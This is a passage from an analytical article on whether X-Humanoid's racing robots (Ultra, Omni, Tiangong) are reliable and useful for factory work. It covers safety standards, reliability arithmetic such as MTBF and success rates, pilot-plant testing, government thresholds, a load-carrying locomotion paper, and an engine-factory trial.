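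The nearest Chinese counterpart is a set of six national standards for humanoids that take effect on 1 April 2027. X-Humanoid led the drafting of the part on motion control. E Lei, the center's head of standards, explained the set in Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* ("From each in its own terms to one common measure", 2026). The standards require a robot to update its readings of its own body at least 200 times a second and to recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. They advise a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, though the newspaper also calls this a "safety red line", which sounds stricter than advice. The article mentions no requirements for emergency stops or falls, so the standards seem to serve a different purpose from ISO 25785-1.

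China also led work on an international performance standard for legged robots, published around 1 September 2026. CCTV News' *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* ("China leads the way: world's first international standard for legged robots published") describes tests of how well a robot copes with stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot could do well in these tests and still have no safe way to shut down.

### What remains at walking speed

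Factory work does not require sprinting, and E Lei told Beijing Daily that the center's priority is now to turn "running fast" into "working steadily". At 1 metre per second, Ultra would need only 10 to 20 centimetres to stop, or about one step, which would remove nearly all of the stopping problem seen at the Games.

Reaction time then matters more than braking. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to detect someone stepping out from behind a shelf, it covers 30 centimetres before it starts to slow down, compared with 15 centimetres at the advised 0.5 metres per second.

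The danger from falls hardly changes, because it comes from the robot's height and weight. Carrying a load makes balancing harder. A 10 kg box held 40 centimetres in front of a 75 kg robot moves the combined centre of mass forwards by nearly 5 centimetres, so the robot has to lean back. If the robot then slips or its battery cuts out, the box falls too.

A smaller humanoid reduces this risk. A 35 kg robot with its center of mass 0.6 metres above the ground would release about 200 joules in a fall, less than a third of Ultra's figure. Tianyi 2.0 is heavier than Ultra, but its wheels should keep it upright when someone cuts the power. Its arms might still drop whatever they were holding.

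## How would anyone know that a humanoid is reliable and usable?

Jack Guo gave Baptista no figures for his two aims, reliability and usability. To engineers, reliability is the chance that a machine does its job without failing for a given time under given conditions. Usability depends on how much time, skill and attention people need to get the job done with the machine. A robot that runs for a year without a fault but needs a programmer for every new size of box is reliable but hard to use. A robot can also be usable but unreliable, for example if a warehouse worker can teach it a task in ten minutes but it falls over twice a day.

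Factories already have measures that would give Guo's words some content.

| Measure | How to work it out | What it mainly describes |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | tasks completed correctly without help ÷ tasks attempted | reliability |
| Cycle time | time for one repetition of the task | output |
| Human interventions per shift | number of times a person has to step in | both |
| Mean time between failures (MTBF) | total operating time ÷ number of failures | reliability |
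| Repair time | average time from a failure until the robot is working again | both |
| Availability | MTBF ÷ (MTBF + repair time) | reliability |
| Battery life | working time on one charge | usability |
| Set-up effort | hours of staff time before a new task runs at the required success rate | usability |

Most of these numbers mean little alone. A robot can improve its cycle time by moving faster and dropping more boxes, and it can have an excellent success rate because an engineer stands beside it and selects the easy boxes for it. A useful claim would include several of these measures for the same robot doing the same task over the same period.

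### What 99% means over a shift

Suppose a robot puts 90 boxes an hour on a shelf, one every 40 seconds. In eight hours it handles 720 boxes. At a success rate of 99%, it fails on

720 × 0.01 = 7.2

of them, so somebody has to sort out about seven boxes a shift.

| Success rate | Failures per shift | Chance of a shift with no failures | Boxes in a row needed to demonstrate the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
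| 99% | 7.2 | 0.07% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 0.72 | 49% | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 0.072, or one in 14 shifts | 93% | 29,956 |

The last column shows how many boxes the robot would have to move without failure before an observer could be 95% confident that it had reached the rate. If the true success rate is p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ, and the observer needs that chance to fall to 5% or less. This would take a little over three hours of faultless work for a rate of 99%, and about 42 shifts for 99.99%. A perfect demonstration with a dozen boxes supports a success rate of only about 78%.

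Whether about seven failures a shift is tolerable depends partly on how much of a person's time each one takes. If each takes five minutes, one robot needs 36 minutes of help per shift. Ten robots would need six hours, which is most of a full-time job. At a 99.99% success rate, the same ten robots would need less than four minutes.

A robot can reach that level with imperfect grasping because it can try again. If its first and second attempts each succeed 99% of the time and it notices every failed grasp, only one box in 10,000 needs a person. But if it notices only nine failures in ten, the rate of unresolved failures rises to about 0.11%, or nearly one a shift. The calculation also assumes that the second attempt is independent of the first, which is optimistic when a box is crushed or at an odd angle. Anyone who reports a success rate should therefore say whether it counts successful retries.

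### Repairs, batteries and new tasks

Availability is the share of the time that a robot is fit to work. With an MTBF of 100 hours and an average repair time of one hour, it is

100 ÷ (100 + 1) ≈ 99%.

If the robot instead has to wait a day for a specialist from the manufacturer, availability drops to

100 ÷ (100 + 24) ≈ 81%.

The robot breaks down equally often in both cases. A factory could therefore gain a lot from stocking spare parts and having a joint that its own staff can swap, even if X-Humanoid never made the joint last longer.

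A poor machine can also have high availability. If a robot stops once every eight hours and a worker restarts it in ten minutes, its availability is 98%. That is far better than the sturdier robot that waits a day for its repair, but somebody still has to be nearby on every shift. Interventions therefore need to be counted separately.

The formula leaves out charging. According to X-Humanoid's brochure, Tiangong 2.0 carries a 48-volt battery of 30 plus 3 amp-hours, or about 1.6 kilowatt-hours. To last an eight-hour shift on that, the robot would have to draw less than 200 watts on average, including its computer. At 800 watts, it would last about two hours and need three battery changes a shift. Unitree gives longer maximum running times for its robots, eight hours for the new H2-X and three for the standard H2, according to Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X ‘Kung Fu Legend Guardian’* (2026).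 Such maximums rarely apply to a robot that is lifting boxes all day.

Set-up effort matters most where work changes often. If engineers need 80 hours to prepare a robot for a task that then runs for 200 shifts, set-up averages 24 minutes of their time per shift. If the factory changes the task every ten shifts, set-up averages eight hours per shift, which is at least as much labor as the robot replaces. The center's "low-code" kit for Tiangong 3.0 is meant to reduce this effort. A fair test would be to time a customer's own staff as they set up a task they had not seen before.

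### The pilot-scale test platform

X-Humanoid does some reliability testing before its robots leave the building. The pilot plant it opened in January 2026, a step between the laboratory and mass production, makes robots in small numbers to find out whether a design can come out the same every time. Huang Zhe, who runs production there, told China News Service that universities and companies can build one or two very capable robots in a laboratory, but that making ten, a hundred or ten thousand is harder than people imagine (*机器人在中试验证平台“毕业”*, "Robots 'graduate' from the pilot test platform", 2026).

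Liu Yizhang, who heads the platform, gives a similar diagnosis in *Capital accelerates humanoid robot mass production* (Guo Yanqi, 2026). He says that consistent quality is hard to ensure without standardisation, and that incompletely tested robots can still carry risks when they reach users. Liu has a service to sell, but Ultra's team also had trouble at the Games with robots that differed from one another.

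Each robot has more than 1,000 parts, and each part has its own code. Huanqiu reports that staff can use the codes to trace where a part came from and where it went. This helps after a failure, though it does not make the parts last longer. If a knee joint breaks at a customer's site, the center can look up its batch and check the other robots that received joints from the same batch.

Workers build the trunk, limbs, head, hips and battery on separate lines and test each module before joining them. Beijing Daily reports that "each part" is tested for one to three hours. "Part" almost certainly means module here, because testing each of 1,000 parts for an hour, one after another, would take six weeks, and China News Service reports that a robot takes a little over a day to go from the parts store to being packed.

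The finished robot then has to pass a two-hour endurance test. Huanqiu also describes tests in heat and cold and on a slope, where an operator steered the robot by remote control. Neither newspaper reports what the robot does during the two hours, whether it carries anything, or what counts as a failure. Walking on a flat floor for two hours would be a much easier test than lifting 10 kg boxes for the same time.

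Another Yizhuang factory, run by the contract manufacturer Lingyi iTech, takes eight to ten hours to test each robot, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *京津冀首个万台级具身智能机器人超级工厂规模投用* ("The Beijing region's first factory for 10,000 embodied robots a year goes into use", 2026). The robots hang from a circular rail and pass through stations that test their functions, movement, communications and safety. X-Humanoid's two hours come on top of the module tests, so comparing the two times doesn't show how much stricter one factory is than the other.

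### Whose robots were the 1,000?

The 1,000 robots in Beijing Daily's report on the plant's launch were a running total, though its phrase "with 1,000 robots rolling off the production line" could suggest a single large batch. Guo Yanqi (2026), in *Beijing center opens platform for scaling up humanoid robots*, calls the robot that came out that day "the center's 1,000th customized prototype". Huanqiu also describes it as the 1,000th prototype customised for a customer.

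The total therefore seems to cover robots that the center built to order. These may include designs by the universities and start-ups that use the plant as well as versions of Tiangong, but none of these accounts gives a breakdown or a starting date for the count. The center finished the plant and began using it in 2025, so most of the robots may date from that year. If the count goes back to the center's founding, it covers at most 26 months.

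The plant's stated figure of 5,000 robots a year is its capacity, not its actual output. By June 2026, Beijing Youth Daily reported that the center's pilot line had delivered more than 1,000 humanoids, which is at least a step beyond producing them.

### What a two-hour test can prove

A two-hour test is good at catching loose connectors, badly fitted joints and other faults that show up almost at once. It is very weak evidence about how long a robot will run. Suppose that failures arrive at random, at a constant average rate. The chance that a robot runs for a time T without failing is then

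e^(−T/MTBF).

A robot with an MTBF of eight hours, which breaks down once a shift on average, has a 78% chance of passing a two-hour test. A robot with an MTBF of two hours would still pass 37% of the time.

The same formula gives the lowest MTBF that a clean test can support. With 95% confidence, that lower bound is the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

MTBF ≥ T ÷ ln 20 ≈ T ÷ 3.

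If one robot passes a two-hour test, the result therefore supports an MTBF of only about 40 minutes. The robot's true MTBF may be far higher, but the test cannot show it.

Testing many robots helps because their hours add up. If 1,000 robots of the same design each ran for two hours without a failure, the total would be 2,000 hours, and the lower bound would rise to about 667 hours. That is about 83 eight-hour shifts, which would be respectable for a factory machine.

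X-Humanoid's 1,000 robots don't establish this figure. They were probably not all of one design, and the center may not have given the earlier ones the same test. More importantly, robots leave the plant only after passing, and staff can repair and retest any that fail. The bound applies only if the count includes every first attempt. If 50 of the 1,000 robots had failed the first time, the estimated MTBF would be about 2,000 hours ÷ 50 failures = 40 hours, even though all 1,000 eventually passed.

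The assumption of a constant failure rate also becomes inaccurate over longer periods. Machines tend to fail more often when new, because of assembly faults, and when old, because gears, bearings and cables wear out. Over a year of 250 eight-hour days, one robot runs for 2,000 hours, the same total as 1,000 new robots in a two-hour test. If a bearing wears out after 1,500 hours, only the robot that works for a year will reveal it.

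Wear matters a great deal in a humanoid because it has so many moving parts. The brochure gives Tiangong 2.0 42 degrees of freedom, or independent movements. If a separate joint drove each one, with an MTBF of 10,000 hours, and any failure stopped the robot, the robot would stop on average every

10,000 ÷ 42 ≈ 238 hours,

which is about once every 30 shifts. Good joints do not guarantee a good robot, and the software, sensors and battery would add failures of their own.

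A more convincing test would run fewer robots for longer. To support an MTBF of 1,000 hours, ten robots of one design could each work for 300 hours without a failure. If there were one failure, their combined running time would have to rise from about 3,000 hours to about 4,700. Some robots would also have to run for months to show wear. The center could speed this up by running joints on a test bench under heavier loads or at higher temperatures, but it would then need to show that they fail the same way as in normal use.

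Public claims about humanoids often lack the numbers needed for even the simple calculation. Xinhua's *Tech innovator advances embodied intelligence with productivity-oriented robots* (2026) describes seven robots from the Shenzhen company Ai² Robotics as "operating reliably" while they served drinks to journalists for seven days. If each robot had worked eight hours a day without a failure, the lower bound on their MTBF would be about 131 hours. The description includes neither working hours nor a failure count, so "reliably" could mean this or something much weaker.

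A general international standard, IEC 61124, sets out tests of this kind for equipment with a constant failure rate. To apply it to a humanoid, a tester would also have to specify the load, floor and walking speed, and decide whether a stumble that the robot recovers from counts as a failure. The legged-robot standard published in September 2026 covers what a robot can do more than how long it can keep doing it.

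### The thresholds that governments have set

Beijing's city government has set numerical reliability standards for some robots, but hardly any for humanoids. The Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology pays makers up to 500,000 yuan for the first use of a new product in a real setting. To qualify, a robot must meet the figures in the *北京市机器人创新产品目录（第四批）* ("Beijing catalogue of innovative robot products, fourth batch", 2026), and an accredited outside laboratory must test it. Neither the maker nor the user may own more than 20% of the other, which makes it harder for a company to arrange a trial with an affiliate.

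| Robot in the catalogue | Thresholds that bear on reliability or endurance |
|---|---|
| Two-legged humanoid for factory work | battery life of at least 2 hours |
| Wheeled sorting robot | at least 99% of picks successful; at least 8 hours of continuous work |
| Robot that empties train toilets | at least 99.5% of connections successful; 30 trains in a row without a fault |
| Robot that uncouples railway wagons | at least 96% success over 300 attempts in a row |
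| Drinks-making robot | at least a 99% "failure-free rate" over 24 hours of continuous running |

The humanoid also has to move at at least 1.5 metres per second and carry at least 5 kg in each arm, but the catalogue sets no success rate or MTBF for it, so a maker could collect the reward without anyone counting how often its robot fails. The drinks robot faces a much harder requirement, a 99% "failure-free rate". If that means the chance of getting through 24 hours without a fault, it corresponds to an MTBF of nearly 2,400 hours.

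The bureau may think it too early to demand this of humanoids, since a threshold that no robot could meet would not help it encourage first uses. Even so, the comparison with sorting robots is awkward, because humanoid makers hope their robots will do similar work.

The national government asks for more detail. In early June 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the commission that oversees state-owned companies (SASAC) launched a programme to train humanoids at real workplaces in ten provinces and cities, including Beijing, and at central state-owned firms. The programme's official explanation, *实景实训推动人形机器人从“能用”跨越到“好用”* ("Real-site training takes humanoids from 'usable' to 'good to use'", China Electronics News, 2026), describes a goal very close to Guo's and also calls for robots to move from "kung fu mode" to "work mode".

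Applicants fill in a planning template that asks for technical targets precise enough to measure, and it names accuracy, efficiency and reliability as examples. The sample entry is for a robot that plugs and unplugs test connectors on finished battery packs. People do this job by hand at several hundred volts, with a risk of electric arcs. The sample asks for:

- a success rate of at least 99%
- at most 15 seconds per cycle
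- at least 98% accuracy in recognising connectors, cables and their condition
- positioning within 0.5 mm and half a degree
- ten robots deployed by November 2026

These are example values to show applicants how to fill in the form, and other tasks can have other targets. They still suggest what officials consider a reasonable ambition. At 15 seconds a cycle, a robot makes 1,920 attempts in an eight-hour shift, so a 99% success rate would leave about 19 failures. The sample does not distinguish between failures where the robot stops and tries again and failures where it bends a live connector, a difference that matters a lot on a high-voltage test line.

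The two percentages are also consistent only if the robot can correct its own errors, because a robot that misreads 2% of connectors and fails each time cannot succeed more than 98% of the time. The sample has no figures for interventions, repair time, mean time between failures or set-up effort, so a robot could meet every target in it and still need an engineer beside it all day.

Tian's *China fast tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI industry under nationwide programme* reports that plans were due by the end of June and progress reports by the end of November. Trivium China's *Beijing turns SOEs into humanoid robot test beds* (2026) says that each province had to find at least 20 uses and each state-owned firm at least ten, with a goal of 10,000 robots deployed by the end of the year. The Xinhua report carried by Huanqiu states the goal more cautiously, as more than 100 valuable uses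 and the capacity to deploy robots on a scale of 10,000.

Targets based on the number of robots can work against reliability, because a factory manager who has to show ten robots by November has a reason to accept ones that need constant help. But the programme also encourages suppliers to charge customers according to the results they get, and proposes to explore insurance for humanoids, both of which favour reliability. A supplier that earns money per box loses money whenever its robot stops, and an insurer has to estimate how often robots fail before it can set a price.

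Judging whether a humanoid is reliable and usable would require records from robots in daily use. Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) describes a possible source, a platform meant to track each robot under its own identity number from development through maintenance to recycling. The ministry's committee on humanoid standards led the project. If owners logged working hours and every repair, the platform could produce the long-run failure rates that a two-hour test cannot.

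## Does learning to run help a robot to work?

Guo argues for racing on the grounds that learning to run gives a robot general mobility. In Baptista's summary, this improves "its ability to cope with different terrain". Baptista gives the example of Omni, which climbed from the first floor to the 17th at the center's headquarters in an internal test in 2026.

Learning to run could help a robot to work in two ways. A program trained to run might already be partway to handling stairs or carrying a box. The team that makes a robot run may also end up with stronger joints, better simulations and more practice at finding faults, all of which would help it build a robot that can do useful work. There is good evidence for the engineering benefits, but very little that the program's training carries over to other tasks.

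### What carries over from the track

Tang Jian, the center's chief technology officer, told Beijing News in August 2026 that the center had designed all of Ultra's and Omni's joints itself and tuned them for torque and speed. It had also moved the heavier joints higher to lighten the lower legs, and fitted batteries that can briefly release a very large current. Shi Haiguang, who runs joint production, said in June, according to Beijing News, that the center would keep improving heat dissipation and torque. A joint that sheds heat better would be as useful for lifting boxes as for running.

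A joint that is good for sprinting may not be good for lifting, though. With the same motor, a joint geared to turn twice as fast has half the torque, or turning force. Sprinting requires legs that swing quickly, while crouching with a box requires high torque at almost no speed. The heat produced in a motor's windings grows with the square of the torque, even when the joint is still, so holding a crouch that needs twice the torque produces heat four times as fast.

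Policies transfer between robots less well than joints do. Tang said that low-level control depends heavily on the body. Engineers have to fine-tune the stiffness of the joints (how hard each one pulls towards its target) and their damping (how strongly each one resists fast movement) for every model, so each model has its own controller. A policy trained for Ultra would not work unchanged on Tiangong 3.0.

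Even on one robot, the skills seem to come from separate programs. Ultra used a different program in each round of the 100 metres, and Tang said that different algorithms could give Omni different abilities. Beijing News's *天工机器人家族添丁，身高1.35米的天工Omni干活能力满分* (2026) ("Omni joins the Tiangong family") reports that Omni crawled on its elbows and legs at its launch in August 2026. The crawling shows that Omni's body is versatile, but not that learning to run helped it to crawl.

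Omni's run with its hands near its face shows how specialised a policy can become. Hua, Sun and Sun (2026) report in *捂脸跑”天工Omni机器人夺冠！娇羞跑姿背后暗藏硬核科技算法* ("The algorithm behind the 'bashful' run") that Omni twists its waist and hips instead of swinging its arms.

With a box, the same run would be a poor choice. A 5 kg box held 40 centimetres in front of the body has a moment of inertia, or resistance to being turned, of

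5 × 0.4² = 0.8 kg·m².

That is nearly three times the figure for a solid cylinder with Omni's full weight of 39 kg and a radius of 12 centimetres. If Omni could hold a box with its hands by its face, it would have to swing the box from side to side with every step.

Balance recovery is more likely to transfer from running to work, because engineers shove virtual robots during training for both running and carrying. In February 2025, the center told Global Times that Tiangong stayed stable under strong impacts. But in its manual for the Tiangong robots it sells, UBTech tells customers not to push them from the side when they are standing, walking or running normally. It also recommends supporting the robot with a bracket before a long standby, in case a low battery shuts it down and it falls. Manufacturers write manuals cautiously, so the warning does not prove that the robot is easy to knock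 over, but people and trolleys do bump into machines in factories.

Some of the test routines are useful for both running and work. In June, engineers had two Tiangong robots walk back and forth inside a yellow zone in the center's test area to prepare them to stay within bounds at the Games. A warehouse robot similarly has to keep to marked routes.

### What a sprint leaves out

Ultra ran the 100 metres final on a flat floor in an empty lane. It did not have to pick anything up, so its weight stayed the same. It also took few steps, about 50 if each one covered two metres. A robot that takes one step a second for half of an eight-hour shift takes 14,400.

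At 1.2 metres a step, a half-marathon takes about 17,600 steps, more than the robot would take in the shift. Running also loads the legs more heavily than walking, so a half-marathon could be a hard test of leg wear. It would not test how well the arms, wrists and grippers hold up.

Sprinting on a flat track doesn't require a robot to choose where to put each foot, either. Skild AI, which develops AI for robots, makes a similar point about acrobatics in *One Model, Any Scenario* (2025). It argues that humanoids have performed cartwheels and backflips for decades, yet hardly any can reliably climb an arbitrary staircase, because stairs require the robot to match its movements to what it sees. Skild AI was promoting its own vision-based system, but the distinction is sound, because a robot can do a backflip without a camera but may trip on an unfamiliar staircase if it misjudges the height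 of a step.

### Omni's climb to the 17th floor

This makes Omni's stair climb more relevant to work than its 400-metre win. Baptista reports the start and end floors but not how long the climb took, how many attempts Omni needed or whether it fell. He also doesn't say whether anyone steered it, steadied it or walked behind it with a safety line.

The details about Omni's sensors come from a much weaker source, an undated personal blog post called *Robotic tests in real environments*. According to the post, Omni relied on one built-in depth camera, which measures the distance to the surfaces in front of it, and used no premade map or external motion-capture cameras. The post also describes Omni walking through corridors by itself and over uneven ground outdoors. It gives no source for this information, so it is unconfirmed that Omni worked without a map or external cameras.

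In China the first floor is normally the ground floor, so Omni climbed 16 storeys. With 25 steps of 16 centimetres per storey, that would be about 400 steps and 64 metres. Lifting Omni's 39 kg that far takes

39 × 9.81 × 64 ≈ 24,500 joules,

or about 7 watt-hours, less than half a percent of what Tiangong 2.0's battery holds. Omni would have used much more than this to hold itself up and run its computer, but at one step a second the climb would have lasted under seven minutes. It was therefore a modest test of endurance.

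It was a better test of consistency. If Omni had a 99.9% chance of getting each step right, its chance of completing 400 in a row would be

0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 67%.

To have a 95% chance of reaching the top, the robot could fail on only about one step in 7,800. A clean climb on the first attempt would therefore be decent evidence of a dependable stair policy, and much stronger evidence than one success after several failures. Omni's size also makes the climb harder. If both robots' legs are half their height, a 16-centimetre step is about 24% of Omni's leg length, compared with 18% of Ultra's.

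The center had already shown a Tiangong robot on stairs in February 2025. Global Times' *China-made humanoid robot 'Tien Kung' completes 134-step outdoor stair challenge* (2025) describes the robot climbing to the top of Haizi Wall Park in Beijing.

| | Tiangong, February 2025 | Omni, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Place | outdoor steps in a park | stairs at the center's headquarters |
| Length | 134 steps | 16 storeys, perhaps 400 steps |
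| Surface | uneven heights, some steps damaged or loose | no details |
| Sensing | vision-based | one depth camera, according to a blog |
| Falls | none, according to the center | no information |
| Attempts and time | no information | no information |

Omni's climb was longer, but office stairs are usually much more regular than those in the park, so it is hard to say which climb was more difficult. The center said Tiangong could also manage height differences of 35 centimetres, and China Daily's *World first for Tiangong robot* adds that it could do so without hitting the steps or treading on their edges.

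The timing fits poorly with Guo's argument. When Tiangong climbed the park's uneven staircase, its top speed was 12 km/h, well under a third of Ultra's average in the 2026 final. It could already run, including on sand and snow, so running may have helped, but the climb did not require anything close to sprinting speed.

Training a robot to move using imperfect camera images does seem to help, judging by another team's paper, *Now You See That*. Sun, Su and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology and Honor, the maker of Ultra's rival Lightning, trained a policy for climbing stairs. They first trained a "teacher" policy that received the exact heights of 693 points on the ground around the robot. They then trained a second policy to copy the teacher's actions using only depth images, to which they added the noise, gaps and distortions of a real camera.

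In simulation, the finished policy succeeded in 99.2% of trials going up stairs and 98.6% going down. Without the spoiled images in training, the rates fell to 45.3% and 42.1%. The team also used separate networks to score the robot's behaviour on three types of terrain: stairs and platforms, gaps, and rough ground. When one set scored all three, success going up stairs dropped to 85.6%.

A single policy can learn to handle many kinds of terrain, but Sun and colleagues achieved this by training it on each kind with its own rewards, not as a by-product of making the robot fast.

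### Teaching the legs to carry a box

Carrying a load differs more from sprinting than climbing stairs does, because the load changes the robot's balance. *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (Fu, Zhong and colleagues, March 2026) describes how a Tiangong 2.0 Pro was trained to walk, squat and put down boxes. Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan and X-Humanoid collaborated on the work. The co-authors include Tang and Xu Zhiyuan, X-Humanoid's head of motion control, so the project may well have drawn on experience from the races.

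Fu and colleagues controlled the robot's legs and arms separately. A learned policy moves the 12 leg joints. For the arms, a vision program outlines the boxes in the camera image, selects one and estimates its position and orientation. A second program then calculates the angles of the 14 arm joints that will bring the arms to the box. This makes the arm movements predictable, but reaching for a box still shifts the robot's weight, so the leg policy also receives the angles and speeds of the arm joints and can adjust the robot's balance as the arms move.

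The policy makes a hundred decisions a second, twice as many as is usual for walking robots. Its command contains the desired forward speed, sideways speed, turning rate and body height. The main equation is

q_cmd(t) = IK(z*) + Δq(t).

Here q_cmd is the set of target angles for the leg joints and z* is the commanded height of the body. IK stands for inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that would put the body at that height. Δq is the correction from the learned policy.

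For example, suppose a leg's thigh and shin are each 40 centimetres long. The knee has to bend by 58 degrees to hold the hip 70 centimetres above the ankle, and by 103 degrees to lower it to 50 centimetres. The offset IK(z*) supplies this bend, so the policy doesn't have to learn how to squat and training can focus on stepping and balance.

During training, the team also rewarded the policy for staying close to a calculated gait in which each foot lifts and lands along a smooth curve. The real robot does not follow this gait directly.

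#### Sensing a load without weighing it

The robot does not directly measure its forward speed, its height or the weight of the box. Fu and colleagues trained another network, the estimator, to infer the body's velocity and height from the last six sets of sensor readings, which cover roughly 0.06 seconds. The estimator also outputs 32 numbers that together summarise other disturbances, such as the pull of a box, but have no fixed individual meanings. If the knees sag more than usual under the same command, for instance, that pattern could help the policy compensate for an unmeasured load.

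In simulation the true velocity v and height z are available, so training can reduce the error

L = ‖v̂ − v‖² + (ẑ − z)² + L_aux,

where v̂ and ẑ are the estimates. The last term, L_aux, trains the 32 numbers by encouraging similar descriptions of similar situations.

The team trained 4,096 virtual robots at once on one graphics card, using proximal policy optimization, a common form of reinforcement learning that limits how far each update can change the policy. The reward had 24 terms, and the one for body height had the largest positive weight. If e is the height error in metres, that term is

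exp(−50|e|),

which gives 0.61 for an error of one centimetre and 0.08 for five. By contrast, a speed error of 0.1 metres per second still earned 96% of the reward for speed. Other terms penalised slipping, stumbling, hard landings and strained joints.

The virtual arms moved at random during training, gently at first and then more strongly as the policy learned to walk. The team also varied the simulated robot and its surroundings.

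| What varied | Range |
|---|---|
| Ground friction coefficient | 0.1 to 3.0 |
| Mass of the robot's base | 5 kg lighter to 10 kg heavier |
| Mass of the hands | 0.1 kg lighter to 0.3 kg heavier |
| Base's center of mass | up to 3 cm off |
| Motor torque | 80% to 120% |
| Delay in sensor readings and in actions | 10 to 50 milliseconds each |
| Shoves | up to 0.5 m/s along each horizontal axis |

Fu and colleagues criticise earlier work for treating a load as a fixed weight on the torso, so it is a little surprising that their own ranges for mass put nearly all the extra weight in the robot's base. A 5 kg box held 40 centimetres in front of the robot pulls it forwards with a torque of about 20 newton-metres, which 0.3 kg in the hands cannot reproduce. The policy still handled such boxes, which is a good sign of its robustness, but there is less reason to expect it to handle a 10 kg box.

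#### The results, and what they leave open

Fu and colleagues compared the full method with two simpler versions. Both used a fixed posture offset, and one also left out the calculated gait. The researchers trained each version three times and tested it on 2,000 virtual robots, which followed random commands for 20 seconds. The full method learned fastest and its robots stayed up longest in training, while the version without the calculated gait learned slowly and erratically.

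The estimator was accurate in simulation. Its mean squared errors correspond to typical errors of about 4.6 centimetres per second in forward speed, 3 centimetres per second in sideways speed and 1 millimetre in height.

For the physical test, the team built a full-size replica of a factory scene from the World Humanoid Robot Games and loaded the policy onto the robot without further training. Fu and colleagues had replaced the robot's hands with grippers made for boxes, and it carried 5 kg boxes between set locations. In one sequence it squatted to place a box on a rack, and in another it first took the box off a stacked pallet.

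They write that the robot "consistently" walked stably, but they don't report how many boxes it moved, how many it dropped or how often someone had to help. Even 30 deliveries in a row without a mistake would only support the claim that the success rate is at least about 90%. They also don't give the total working time or the number of breakdowns, so the experiment can't show how well the robot would work over a full shift. They made the comparison with the simpler versions only in simulation, so they didn't measure how much the posture offset helps a physical robot.

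The paper is still the best evidence that the center's work on movement can lead to something useful. Fu and colleagues used the same broad method as sprint training, but they do not describe starting from a running policy. They designed a new controller and trained it with rewards suited to carrying.

### Is racing a good stress test?

Supporters of racing can still argue that the track is a good place to find faults. Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026) reports the argument that the real purpose of research on running is to refine balance, adaptation to terrain and quick responses rather than speed, and that a robot also needs these abilities to cross obstacles in a factory or climb stairs.

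Speed makes some faults easier to see. During a 50-millisecond delay, a robot travels 58 centimetres at Ultra's average speed in the final, but only 5 centimetres at 1 metre per second. Engineers might miss the delay in a walking robot but notice it at once in a sprinting one. The Games also exposed differences between supposedly identical robots, and a policy that worked in trials but failed on the competition track. A factory would want the center to fix both problems. But a sprint wouldn't reveal a misjudged grasp or a slowly fraying arm cable.

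Other contests test more of what Guo means by mobility. X-Humanoid (2026) announced that Tiangong 3.0 had won the Robot Warrior Challenge in Yizhuang on 18 April, completing a course with pendulums and barriers fully autonomously. *Robots smash grueling 3,100-step mountain climb in a world first* (Thompson, 2026) describes a contest on Mount Tai in eastern China, where nearly 90 robots, some of them humanoid, tackled uneven stone steps. That course had nearly eight times as many steps as the estimated 400 in Omni's climb. A good result there would be better evidence of mobility than a fast 100 metres, particularly if the organisers published every fall and every intervention.

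Jonathan Hurst judges robots by their hours of autonomous, economically valuable work, and Ultra's sprint counts for little by that standard. The sprint lasted less than nine seconds, was autonomous only between the start and stop commands, and involved no useful work. Experts quoted in AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026), which OPB carried, also pointed out that conditions on a track are relatively predictable.

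The roboticist Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at MIT, spoke to Scientific American after the April half-marathon. He said that watching a robot do one thing well "fools us into thinking that it has the same general competence as a human".

In October, Unitree released a video of its new H2-X robot kicking in a car door and doing a flip off a platform about 4 metres high. The next day, the robot failed a side flip at a live demonstration and lost part of a leg, according to Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026). One accident is not enough to estimate how often the H2-X fails, but it shows why a successful video is poor evidence of reliability. Unitree intends the robot for security and emergency rescue, where a second attempt may not be possible.

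Hurst's standard is for judging a finished robot worker, so it is compatible with the argument that racing helps to develop one. His standard is the right one for Guo's new aim. Tang calls load, stability, reliability and efficiency "linear" bottlenecks, on which the industry is making steady progress. He calls generalising to new situations a "non-linear" bottleneck, and does not know when anyone will solve it. Racing could plausibly help with stability and some parts of reliability, but running in an empty lane gives a robot almost no practice with unfamiliar situations.

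The center could test the stronger version of Guo's claim fairly easily. It could train two carrying policies for the same robot, one starting from a running policy and the other from scratch, then compare their training time and their falls on stairs and cluttered floors. Neither Baptista nor Fu and colleagues report such a comparison.

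## What work have the center's robots done so far?

X-Humanoid's best-documented work is at the Beijing Foton Cummins engine factory in Changping, in the north of the city. The walking Tiangong 2.0 and the wheeled Tianyi 2.0 have moved boxes of parts there, but Ultra has not.

### From a contest to an engine factory

The trial grew out of the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games, which included work contests as well as races. Xinmin Weekly describes robots that found boxes of different sizes, lifted them and sorted them onto shelves. It adds that Tiangong 2.0 and Tianyi had since gone to "work" (the magazine's quotation marks) at the engine factory. Fu and colleagues tested their carrying policy in a replica of a factory scene from the same Games.

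The factory is a 50:50 joint venture between the American company Cummins and the Chinese vehicle maker Beiqi Foton, according to Gao's *Beijing Foton Cummins starts engine production*. Neither company is among the shareholders that X-Humanoid names, so the factory has less reason than the center to exaggerate how well the robots work.

The plant was also highly automated before any humanoid arrived. Cummins' *A plant that's ahead of its time* (2020) describes a network of sensors and analytics that could almost predict some defects and bottlenecks. Kyson's *Foton Cummins Has Launched The Future Workstation* (2025) describes camera-guided robots that assemble parts with millimetre precision, and driverless carts linked to an automated warehouse.

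Driverless carts can bring a box to the right part of the factory, but someone still has to move it onto a shelf. This is awkward to automate because carts do not always stop in the same place, boxes come in several sizes and shelves are at different heights. A fixed robot arm works best when everything is in the positions it was programmed for, and it can reach only nearby shelves. A mobile robot with cameras could adjust to each box and move between racks.

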